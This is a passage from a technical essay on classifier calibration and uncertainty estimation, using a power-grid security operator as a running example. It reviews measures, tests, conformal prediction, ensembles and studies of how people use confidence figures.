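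Some researchers therefore measure miscalibration by the loss it causes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure by Hu and Wu based on the payoff someone loses by trusting the predictor in a given decision. In the grid example, this loss is 17.8 for each state in the first row, or about 16 per state overall. Their measure, the *calibration decision loss*, is the largest such loss over all possible decisions, with payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1. Hu and Wu proved that, apart from constant factors, it lies between the square of the ECE and the ECE. With an ECE of 0.02 and a worst cost of 1000, that range is about 0.4 to 20 per state, so a utility can learn little about its potential loss from the ECE alone.

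Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss in full generality. They can estimate it if they compare the classifier only with corrections that never reverse the order of its probabilities. A utility that knows its own costs can more easily add them up over the test cases, as above.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A predictor that gives every grid state the same probability of being insecure, equal to the overall share of insecure states, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help operators choose which states to check.

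Calibration alone is not enough to choose between two classifiers. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who gives a 50% chance of rain every day, with a miscalibrated one, who gives 0%, 49%, 51% or 100%. In the paper's example, people who rely on the miscalibrated forecaster never do worse on average, whatever they are deciding, and often do better.

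But preferring the more informative predictor can also be a mistake. Of the 10,000 states in the table, 3.07% are insecure. A predictor that always gave 3.07% would lead the operator to simulate every state, at a total cost of about 23,000. Acting on the classifier in the table costs her about 183,000, even though its Brier score is better (0.0258 compared with 0.0298). Correcting the classifier's probabilities, which is often easy with enough recorded outcomes, makes it cost slightly less than the constant predictor.

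### Groups within the average

Because calibration concerns averages, it can hold overall but fail badly for a recognizable group. Suppose a classifier assigns each of 10,000 states a 0.001 probability of being insecure, and 10 of them are insecure, as predicted. All 10 are among the 100 states with a line out, while the other 9,900 have every line in service. The operator does nothing in any of the 10,000 states, and her average cost is 1 per state, as she expected. But 10% of the states with a line out are insecure, so doing nothing in those states costs an average of 100 per state, when a simulation would have cost 3.

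Calibration errors can cancel out in the total. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, considers this worst for safety when a model is overconfident in cases where it reports low uncertainty and underconfident where it reports high uncertainty. He suggests dividing the cases by reported uncertainty and testing each part.

The groups that matter to an operator when testing calibration are those she can recognize beforehand, such as states with a line out or days above a certain temperature. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) instead grouped cases by how they turned out. It studied classifiers of clinical conditions and found a much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class, whether it used 5 bins or 50. Grouping by outcome exaggerates such differences. If a perfectly calibrated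 classifier gives each of 1,000 states a 3% chance of being insecure, about 30 will be insecure, and in that group the average prediction is 3% while the outcome rate is 100%.

### When conditions change

A hidden failure of this kind shows up when the mix of cases changes. In a storm season, half of the states that receive a prediction of 0.001 might have a line out. If the frequencies within the two groups stay the same, 5% of these states are now insecure, fifty times the predicted share. The classifier is no longer calibrated, even though neither it nor the behavior of the grid has changed.

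Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) did the best-known early experiments on this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers with several methods for estimating uncertainty, then tested them on photographs degraded in steps with blur, noise and similar changes. Calibration worsened with every method as the changes became stronger. Good calibration on ordinary test images was also a poor guide to calibration on degraded ones. Temperature scaling, for instance, worked well on ordinary images but much less well on degraded ones, where ensembles did best.

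The networks in those experiments are now old. Hekler and colleagues' 2025 study, which found underconfidence on familiar images, also found that newer networks were better calibrated than older ones under distribution shift. But corrections fitted to familiar images became less reliable as the shift grew, and in severe cases they sometimes made calibration worse. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) review current methods and reach a similar conclusion. Most methods are calibrated only if the test cases come from the same source as the training data. When they don't, some methods report higher uncertainty and others don't.

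A calibration test is evidence about the conditions it covered. A utility that has tested its classifier on data from ten mild summers knows little about how reliable its probabilities will be in an extreme heat wave, when the operator needs them most.

### How many cases a rare failure takes

Even in stable conditions, small probabilities are hard to check because there are so few failures to count. Suppose engineers take $n$ independent states to which the classifier gave 0.001, run the full simulation on each, and find all of them secure. If the true frequency of insecure states were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

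$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The operator is right to do nothing only if $p$ is below about 0.002. To support the claim that $p is that low, the engineers need about 1,500 states with no insecure ones among them. If one is insecure, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$ and they need nearly 2,400 states.

A good classifier may well fail a test this small. If the true frequency of insecure states is 0.001, the chance of 1,500 secure states in a row is only 22%. With 10,000 states, the engineers can allow up to 12 insecure ones and still conclude with 95% confidence that the frequency is below 0.002. The same classifier would pass this larger test about 79% of the time.

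At 2 per simulation, 10,000 states would cost about as much as 20 missed dangers, so a utility might think the test worthwhile. Getting independent states is harder, because readings taken five minutes apart on the same afternoon describe nearly the same state. If only one state per day counts as independent, collecting 1,500 takes four years and collecting 10,000 takes 27. Engineers can construct artificial states to save time, but the result then depends on their assumptions about which states occur. A separate bound for each of 20 possible line outages would need 1,500 cases per outage.

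If a missed danger cost 20 million instead of 1000, doing nothing would be right only if the probability of danger were below about one in ten million. The same formula would then require about 30 million independent cases without a failure, which would take 82,000 years at one case a day.

This difficulty is older than modern machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no realistic amount of testing can confirm that a program such as a flight control system meets its designers' target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Redundancy doesn't solve the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 cases would fail together once in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but showing independence takes as much testing as the original claim. The copies of image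 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained often made the same mistake on the same picture, which suggests that independence would be a bad assumption for neural networks.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees the program run for $t$ hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. Having even that much confidence in a billion hours of failure-free operation would require first observing a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

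These arguments apply only to evidence from testing. Engineers can also prove some properties of a conventional program from its code, and they can add protective devices so that no single component needs such a low failure rate. For a trained classifier, testing is a larger part of the evidence, and a retrained version starts with no record. So the third premise can hold for a threshold of 0.002, given years of representative data, but tests can't establish it for one in ten million.

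### Tests that end in pass or fail

An assessor given an ECE must still decide how much error is too much. Valentin argues that a safety specification needs a pass-or-fail verdict, with a known chance of rejecting a good model. His tests are for forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature or the flow on a power line, not for class labels. Each forecast is a probability distribution, which can be used to calculate intervals. For example, a calibrated model's 80% intervals contain 80% of the outcomes.

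Let $\hat c(\lambda)$ be the share of $N$ outcomes that fall inside the intervals of level $\lambda$. The model passes if

$$\hat c(\lambda) \geq \lambda - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}} - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \lambda$$

The square root term allows for chance, and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of rejecting a good model, usually 5%. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is an error that the engineers consider harmless. Without it, the test would reject any model that is even slightly overconfident, given a large enough sample. The test rejects models only for overconfidence, because intervals that contain too many outcomes only make the user more cautious.

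Valentin tried the method on 365 forecasts of the daily high temperature at a weather station, each based on the previous 30 days. A strict test for errors in either direction rejected the model ($p = 0.001$) because its forecasts had a small consistent bias. The model passed a test for overconfidence with a tolerance of 2%. Valentin considers both results legitimate, the first for a scientist who wants unbiased forecasts and the second for an engineer who wants wide enough intervals. An assessor would still want the choice of test fixed before anyone sees the data. The engineer may also care about bias, since underestimating the flow on a power line is dangerous. With 365 forecasts and this tolerance, a model whose forecasts are too low by half their stated standard deviation would usually pass the overconfidence test.

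The test is also lenient. With 365 forecasts, the allowance for chance is 0.064, so together with the tolerance, 95% intervals can pass if they contain only 87% of the outcomes. With 20 forecasts, 66% would be enough. Having less data therefore makes this test easier to pass, although it makes the bound of $3/n$ harder to meet. The engineers would need about 375,000 forecasts to reduce the allowance to 0.002, so the method is better suited to finding gross overconfidence than to supporting claims about rare failures.

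Another version runs while the system is in use. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this because someone who checks the result every day will eventually see a false alarm. Valentin instead starts with the number 1 and, after each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability if the model is overconfident by a specified amount, divided by the outcome's probability if the model is calibrated. If the model is calibrated, the chance that this number ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

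The same idea works for the grid classifier. To check whether states with a predicted probability of 0.001 are in fact insecure with frequency 0.02, the monitor multiplies its running product by $0.02/0.001 = 20$ for each insecure state and by $0.98/0.999 \approx 0.981$ for each secure one. If the true frequency is 0.02, the alarm will usually come with the second insecure state, after roughly a hundred states. But the monitor has to know the outcomes, and the operator does nothing in these states, so the utility would have to simulate a random sample of them.

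For his second demonstration, Valentin simulated a robot that estimates its position from noisy distance measurements. The robot also drifts slightly, which its motion model ignores. He ran the simulation 20 times at each of three drift strengths, for 500 steps per run. The monitor raised no alarms at half the normal drift. It raised an alarm in 3 runs at normal drift, typically after about 330 steps, and in 9 runs at double drift, typically after about 143. Valentin presents this pattern of more frequent and earlier alarms as the model gets worse as the behavior that a safety case needs. However, the monitor gave no alarm in 11 of the 20 runs at double drift.

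## Methods that produce uncertainty estimates

A calibration test can show that a classifier's probabilities are wrong, but it does not correct them. To get better probabilities, engineers can adjust the scores a trained network produces. They can also look for signs that the network had too little training data similar to an input, such as disagreement between several networks. The third premise holds only if at least one such method works on the data a utility has.

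### Correcting the scores afterwards

The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which helps if the network is overconfident. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on labeled cases not used in training.

With two classes, a probability of $p$ for "insecure" corresponds to a gap of $\ln((1-p)/p)$ between the raw scores. In the invented test of 10,000 grid states, 9,000 states had a predicted probability of 0.001, but 2% of them were insecure. These two probabilities correspond to gaps of 6.907 and 3.892, so the temperature that turns 0.001 into 0.02 is 6.907/3.892, or about 1.77. It changes all four rows of the test:

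| Stated probability | After dividing by 1.77 | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The operator now simulates the 9,000 states instead of ignoring them, and her total cost falls from about 183,000 to about 23,000. But the correction overshoots in the second and fourth rows and moves the third in the wrong direction. Since 0.78 is below her upper threshold of 0.8, she also simulates the 50 most dangerous states when she should redispatch. She therefore simulates every state, as she would with no classifier. A temperature of about 1.70, which gives the lowest loss over the whole table, leads to the same actions.

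*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, describes Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which are both more flexible, as the most widely used corrections. Platt scaling multiplies the gap by one number and adds another. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, so it could match all four rows of the table. It relies on the classifier to rank the cases correctly. It also needs enough outcomes to determine every part of the curve, and the 0.90 row has only 50 states.

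Corrections such as temperature scaling take almost no computation and can greatly improve calibration. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) reports a fault classifier with an accuracy of 95.7% and a calibration error of 0.188. A simpler convolutional network had an accuracy of only 79.3% but a lower calibration error, 0.121. After temperature scaling, the more accurate classifier's reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal.

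Corrections of this kind cannot detect missing knowledge, because they use only the scores. Two grid states with the same raw scores get the same corrected probability, even if the training data contain thousands of states like the first and none like the second.

### Ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods

To build a *deep ensemble*, engineers train several networks, perhaps five, on the same data from different random starts, then run them all on each input and average their probabilities. They use the networks' disagreement, usually measured as mutual information, to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as using one, which matters little for a small grid classifier but a lot for a large language model.

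Bayesian methods average predictions over all plausible sets of weights, because the data never determine a single set. Sets that explain the data better have more influence on the average. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it.

*Monte Carlo dropout* is one approximation. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at every step. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but here they leave it on, run the same input many times and use the average and spread of the results. *A Fuzzy Reinforcement LSTM-based Long-term Prediction Model for Fault Conditions* (2024), which concerns nuclear power plants, uses 100 runs per prediction. The method needs only one trained network, but the spread depends partly on the share of units the engineers choose to switch off.

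The *Laplace approximation* estimates uncertainty from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The more steeply the loss rises when a weight changes, the more tightly the data constrain that weight. The method therefore describes the plausible weights by a bell curve centered on the trained ones, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. Each raw score then has a standard deviation as well as a value. For example, if the raw score for "insecure" is 3.5 below that for "secure", its probability is 0.029. If that gap has a standard deviation of 2, averaging over the bell curve raises the probability to about 0.095.

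Averaging over the bell curve of weights also helps with the problem Hein and colleagues proved, that confidence approaches certainty far from the training data. The gap between class scores still grows in proportion to the distance, but so does its standard deviation, so the averaged probability levels off below 1. Calculating the curvature for every weight takes a lot of computation, so engineers often do it only for the last layer. The bell curve also covers only weights near those of one trained network, and training from another random start might have led to quite different weights.

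Ensembles have performed well in practice. They did best in the 2019 tests by Ovadia and colleagues on degraded photographs. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) cites a comparison on faults in rotating machinery in which ensembles often recognized unfamiliar inputs well and handled noise. Comparing methods is difficult, though. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) points out that researchers report mutual information for Bayesian models but variance for ensembles, so the numbers are on different scales.

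### What ensemble disagreement measures

Young argues that disagreement among the models in an ensemble can reflect their training rather than how much knowledge they lack. The argument rests on two theorems, one in which disagreement vanishes even though knowledge is missing and one in which the amount of disagreement is arbitrary.

The first theorem concerns networks that train on many versions of a problem. Suppose a utility simulates thousands of grids and gives the network only data from normal days on each. The network must predict whether the grid would be secure without a certain line, and the data contain no information about this. In half of the simulated grids, the answer is "secure" with 90% probability, and in the other half it is "insecure" with 90% probability. Predicting a 50% probability of "secure" gives the lowest average loss. As training improves, every member of the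 ensemble gets closer to 50%, so the members agree.

The missing knowledge amounts to 0.53 bits throughout. An ensemble that represented it accurately would have half its members predict 10% and half predict 90%. Young tested the theorem on an abstract version of this problem with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The average disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end.

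The second theorem concerns a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples determine and leaves the rest of the random starting values as they were. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of $\alpha$, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ at right angles to all the training examples. If the true weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$. The ensemble is therefore right only if $\alpha$ happens to equal $\tau$. A builder who doubles $\alpha$ quadruples the reported variance without changing the data. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 models, the measured variance followed the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

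These results are compatible with the practical successes. In the second theorem, both variances contain the factor $\lVert P_N x \rVert^2$, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by how far they depart from the training data. A test of whether unfamiliar inputs cause more disagreement depends only on that ranking. Ovadia and colleagues measured the quality of the predicted probabilities, which averaging can improve even when the disagreement is a poor estimate of missing knowledge.

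Young's experiments all use constructed problems, and Young places practical ensembles between the two extremes. Earlier work also showed how to repair the second fault by drawing the starting weights from the assumed distribution of the true weights and pulling the weights toward those starting values during training. A utility can reasonably use disagreement among ensemble members to choose which states to simulate first, but it should be more careful about using the number of bits to calculate the value of searching the logs.

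### Distance from the training data

Some methods need only one network and one run per input. They take the internal representation that the network computes just before its raw scores and measure how far it is from those of the training examples. One version measures the distance to the nearest few examples, and another fits a bell curve to each class and measures the distance to its center. If the distance is large, the system treats the input as unfamiliar. Storing the examples takes memory, but searching them takes far less computing than 100 runs with dropout.

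The weak point is the representation, because training tends to make a network discard information that doesn't help separate the classes in its data. If one line was always in service in the records, the network may have discarded the reading for that line. A state with the line out could then have almost the same representation as a normal day, and the distance between them would be small. Builders can constrain the network so that different inputs keep different representations, but this may reduce accuracy.

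A distance is also not a probability, since an unfamiliar state may be secure and a familiar one may be close to its limits. The operator can use the distance to judge when not to rely on the 3%, but not as a replacement for that figure.

### Evidential networks

An *evidential network* outputs a range of possible probabilities in a single run. With two classes, it produces two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, that resemble counts of insecure and secure states. The probability of "insecure" is $a/(a+b)$, and the total $a+b$ represents the amount of evidence behind it. The pairs (3, 97) and (300, 9,700) both give a probability of 3%, but the second indicates a hundred times as much evidence and therefore much less epistemic uncertainty.

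The difficulty is that the training data contain labels and no true amounts of evidence. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues (2022) that minimizing a loss doesn't reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The grid example shows why. Suppose 3% of the states with certain measurements are insecure. The builders can score the network's output in two ways:

- They can score the average probability. Both pairs give 3%, so both have the same loss, and training has no reason to prefer either.
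- They can score every possible probability separately and average the losses. The loss is lowest at exactly 3%, so any spread around 3% adds to it. The average loss is 0.1400 for the pair 3 and 97, 0.1348 for 300 and 9,700, and approaches 0.1347 as the evidence grows without limit.

The second kind of scoring pushes the evidence upwards during training, even if the records contain only 100 such states. Builders can add a penalty on the evidence, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the penalty's strength. That uncertainty may still rank inputs usefully in a particular application, but training doesn't guarantee this, so a utility would have to test it.

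### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces the prediction sets that the max-min rule needs, and it comes with a proof. It works with any classifier, including an ensemble or a network with corrected scores. In the usual version, as *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026) sets it out, engineers train the classifier on one part of the data and keep $m$ labeled cases aside. They then proceed as follows:

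1. For each of these cases, they calculate a *nonconformity score*, such as 1 minus the softmax score of the true class. It is high when the true class was a surprise.
2. They sort the $m$ scores and find the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the threshold $\hat q$.

3. For a new input, they calculate the nonconformity score that each class would have if it were the true one, and include every class whose score is at most $\hat q$.

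With 999 cases and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The guarantee follows from counting. If the old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, then the score of the new case's true class is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks. It is therefore among the $k$ smallest with a probability of at least $k/(m+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ by the choice of $k$. Tied scores can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a bad one produces larger sets.

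Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a power grid. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, it fails when new inputs come from conditions different from those of the calibration cases, as in a heat wave. It can also fail in ordinary weather because successive hours resemble each other. *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026) applies the method to the amount of spare generation a grid should hold, and notes that a rigorous guarantee for such data requires calibrating in blocks of time.

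The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so a system that always answers "secure" can meet it if insecure states are rare enough. Engineers can fix this by guaranteeing coverage (that the set includes the true class) for each class separately, with its own threshold. They calculate the threshold for "insecure" from insecure calibration cases alone, so that at least 99% of insecure states get a set that includes "insecure". The same technique works for other groups, and *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026), a study of reactor physics, describes it under the name Mondrian conformal prediction.

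Coverage by class comes close to giving the operator what she needs. Suppose the method assigns the set "secure" alone to 80% of secure states and 1% of insecure ones. If 1% of all states are insecure, about 0.013% of the states with that set are insecure. In a heat wave, when 10% of all states are insecure, the figure is about 0.14%. Both figures are below her threshold of 0.2%, so she doesn't need to act in these states, provided the heat wave doesn't change how often the method misses an insecure state.

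The method requires enough calibration data from the rare class. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and fewer than 99 insecure calibration cases, $k$ is larger than the number of scores, so no finite threshold exists. The method must then include "insecure" in every set, and the operator has to simulate every state. If the operator collects one independent state per day and 1% of states are insecure, collecting 99 insecure cases takes about 27 years. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the minimum rises to 999 insecure cases. Simulated insecure states can supply the missing cases, but the guarantee then applies to states like the simulated ones.

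Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each input from finite data without assumptions about how the data are distributed. They instead aim for good coverage where a classifier is confident and wrong. Their method groups cases by the classifier's confidence and by a separate score for how far the classifier is from the best possible one. It generally improved coverage within classes and other groups, though the tests used only images.

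### Results from power grids and control systems

*Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) tests a strict version of the distance idea on real operating data. The method estimates the critical clearing time, which is how long a short circuit can last before the generators on a grid fall out of step with each other. Engineers normally find this time by simulation. The method instead searches an archive for past states in which exactly the same lines were switched on and combines their simulated clearing times. If it finds no such state, it abstains and refers the case to a full simulation.

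The data were seven months of hourly states from ELES, the Slovenian transmission operator, and a large artificial archive for a standard test grid with 39 connection points. On the test grid, the same lines were always on, and the method could answer 99.9996% of cases. On the Slovenian grid, it could answer 73.5%, but only 56.3% when limited to data recorded no later than the state in question. The Slovenian records contain 1,785 combinations of switched lines, and 1,049 of them each occurred in only one hourly state. An archive frozen at a fixed date could support at most 2.84% of later states.

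Cerar and colleagues then used the method to screen for unsafe states, meaning those with a clearing time below a chosen limit:

| Grid | Limit | Unsafe states | Unsafe states referred | All states referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test grid | 100 ms | 514 | 70.2% | 1.8% |
| Test grid | 150 ms | 2,207 | 90.9% | 10.5% |
| Test grid | 200 ms | 5,908 | 94.5% | 27.5% |
| Slovenian | 150 ms | 666 | 92.5% | 51.1% |
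| Slovenian | 200 ms | 2,740 | 97.5% | 81.3% |

In the last row, the method caught 97.5% of the unsafe states by sending 81% of all states to simulation, while sending a random 81% would have caught about 81% of them. Of the 823 states the method did not send, about 68, or 8%, were unsafe. The operator in the grid example should skip simulation only if the probability of danger is below 0.2%, although her costs don't carry over exactly because a short clearing time is not yet a blackout. On the test grid with the strictest limit, the method sent few states to simulation but missed about 150 of the 514 most dangerous ones.

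Abstaining did not clearly improve detection either. The retrieval method caught 96.8% of the unsafe Slovenian states. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and always gives an answer, caught 96.4% when Cerar and colleagues allowed it the same number of referrals. Chance could explain the difference. The retrieval method does give investigators a record of the past states behind every answer, which they can check. The team also tested whether several statistics of how well the archive supports an estimate could predict that estimate's error. None ranked first on both grids, so a utility would have to use its own data to choose one.

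Some power-grid classifiers compute a probability but make little use of it. The system in *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) estimates the probability that a fault will make the grid unstable and raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.5. It caught 97.5% of unstable events on a grid with 118 connection points and 89.5% on one with 36, even though its training data included other cases from both grids. A lower threshold would catch more of the events it missed on the smaller grid but would also raise more false alarms.

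In *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, Cremer and Strbac (2019) trained an ensemble, corrected its scores with Platt scaling and chose the prediction with the lower expected cost, counting a missed alarm as much worse than a false one. On data from the French transmission grid and a small test grid, this reduced both wrong predictions and risk. They also point out that training databases usually contain far more secure states than insecure ones, and that engineers often add or duplicate insecure states to compensate. This raises the share of insecure states, so the scores are too high until someone corrects them, for example with Elkan's formula.

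In the computers that run water treatment plants and factories, the main use of conformal prediction so far is to limit false alarms. In *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) trained a network to reproduce sensor readings and treated a large reproduction error as a sign of a fault or an attack. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction and adjusted it as conditions drifted. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) also used conformal prediction to control false alarms, and to monitor whether their detector was getting worse over time.

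A limit on false alarms is useful because too many can lead operators to ignore real alarms or shut a plant down unnecessarily. But it guarantees coverage only for the "normal" class, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. A matching guarantee for missed attacks is much harder to obtain because attacks are rare and new ones differ from old ones. The system in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), tested on network traffic from connected devices, defers to a human analyst whenever the prediction set doesn't contain exactly one class.

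The third premise therefore has better support for some purposes than for others. Engineers can correct scores with little computation and rank states well enough to decide which to examine first. The evidence that they can reliably estimate a 0.1% probability for a grid in unfamiliar conditions is much weaker.

### Language models as classifiers

Companies also use language models to sort cases, for example to decide whether a request follows a policy. Earlier tests found that many such models are overconfident when they state their confidence in words. An alternative is to present the options as lettered answers and apply softmax to the raw scores of the letters. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that do this, each with its own fitted temperature.

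The developers tested the models on 7,800 generated decisions whose answers a program can check. Three versions that can also reason before answering had calibration errors of 2.4, 3.3 and 5.2 percentage points. Three competing models had errors of 8.9, 13.8 and 19.3 points and were overconfident. These comparisons need independent confirmation because the developers built the test. Still, the results show that calibration varies widely among language models used in this way, so a user can't assume that a new one is calibrated.

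The models also use the probability to determine whether to reason before answering, which they do only if the top option has a probability below 90%. This is the same policy as running the full simulation only for doubtful grid states. The largest version answered 39% of the test questions immediately and was right on 96% of those. On the rest, writing out its reasoning first raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94.

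The way people use a calibrated model can make it miscalibrated. Zhuang and colleagues had one of their models judge answers written by other models. When it gave an individual answer a confidence score of 80% to 90%, the answer was correct 92% of the time. They then had it judge 32 answers to the same question and kept the one with the highest score. The selected answers with scores in the same range were correct only 78% of the time. Choosing the highest score favors answers whose scores are too high by chance, and the effect grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

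The same problem could arise in a control room without a language model. Suppose an optimizer proposes 32 redispatch plans, a classifier estimates the risk of each, and the operator picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If every plan actually carries a 3% risk, and the estimated odds are typically off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, the lowest estimate will be around 1%. The operator would wrongly think that plan was three times as safe as the rest.

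Zhuang and colleagues found that engineers have to calibrate the whole procedure, including how it selects an answer. They looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate below 5%. When they set the thresholds on individual answers and applied them to the best of 16, the error rate was too high in 44 of 67 combinations of models, but it stayed within the limit in all 67 when they set the thresholds on the selected answers. However, corrections fitted to selected answers still left the models up to 6.1 points overconfident on new datasets.

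## Decisions that a human must justify

The argument's fourth premise is that overseers and automatic rules decide better with a calibrated estimate than without one. But an overseer may misread even a calibrated estimate, ignore it or rely on it too heavily. She must also answer for her decision, perhaps to a regulator or a court, so the estimate has to help her justify the decision as well as make it.

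### Grounds, alternatives and a record

To justify a decision, the operator must give her reasons for it, explain why she rejected the alternatives, and leave a record that others can examine later. Suppose she did nothing, a line failed and part of the city lost power. If the screen showed only the label "secure", she can cite that label and, at most, the average error rate of such labels. If it showed a 0.1% probability that the grid was insecure, she can point out that doing nothing had an expected cost of 1, compared with 2.01 for the simulation. If it showed 3%, the same calculation counts against her, because doing nothing had an expected cost of 30, compared with 2.3 for the simulation.

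An investigator can use these figures to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. Doing nothing was right at a 0.1% risk of failure, even if the grid then failed, and wrong at 3%, even if the grid held. However, the strength of the 0.1% figure as a defense depends on how well it was tested.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and a control-room operator who picks one may have to explain why she rejected the others. A probability of failure for each plan would let her compare their expected costs, provided the builders had corrected for the lowest estimate's tendency to be too low.

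A useful record of a decision contains the probability the operator saw, the version of the model, the actions open to her and their costs at the time. With enough records, an auditor can check separately whether about 3% of the states given a 3% probability of being insecure were insecure, and whether the operator chose sensibly given that probability. The published timeline of the Tempe crash lists the software's labels but not its scores, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the evidence favored each label.

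Such a record may also make operators too cautious. An operator who expects blame for any failure that follows a stated risk may redispatch when the risk is only 0.1%, spending 10 to avoid an expected loss of 1. A utility can counter this by setting the thresholds in advance and judging operators by whether they followed them.

### Why an explanation is not a substitute

Many tools explain a label instead of giving its probability. The explanation lists the inputs that led the classifier to its answer, such as a low voltage in the north. An operator who knows that the voltage sensor is broken can then discount the label. But the explanation does not show how often such labels are wrong. A calibrated probability does, though it does not help the operator decide which sensor to check.

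Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both kinds of information. In the first experiment, 72 people recruited online used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions and could keep her own answer or adopt the model's each time. Half the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

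When participants could not see the model's confidence, they adopted its answer about equally often at every confidence level. When they could see it, they adopted the answer much more often if the confidence was above 80%. Their trust therefore followed the model's reliability more closely, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. Participants seldom disagreed with the model when it was confident, so trusting it more could improve their answers only slightly. When the model was unsure, participants also found the case hard, and their own answers were no better than the model's.

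In the second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how much each fact contributed to the model's prediction. They followed the model about as often as people without extra information, whether its confidence was high or low. Groups of nine are too small to rule out a modest effect, and the first experiment's eight conditions also had only nine people each.

These participants could rely only on their own judgment when they doubted an answer. A grid operator can order a simulation, which in the example is far more reliable than either she or the classifier. The experiment shows that recognizing a doubtful answer helps little without a better way to find the right one. Because the operator has a better way, the experiment doesn't show that confidence figures are useless to her.

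Explanations can also increase confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet their confidence rose. They had learned beforehand that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they should have followed it more often. Similarly, in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians were significantly more confident with the tool, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly.

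### Trials of prediction sets and of human-AI teams

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) obtained a more favorable result with prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They ran a randomized trial with 450 people and published their analysis plan beforehand. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable classes, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, which is larger when the model is less certain. Both kinds of set contained the true class about equally often.

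The table gives the improvement in accuracy from the conformal sets, measured in standard deviations of accuracy among participants.

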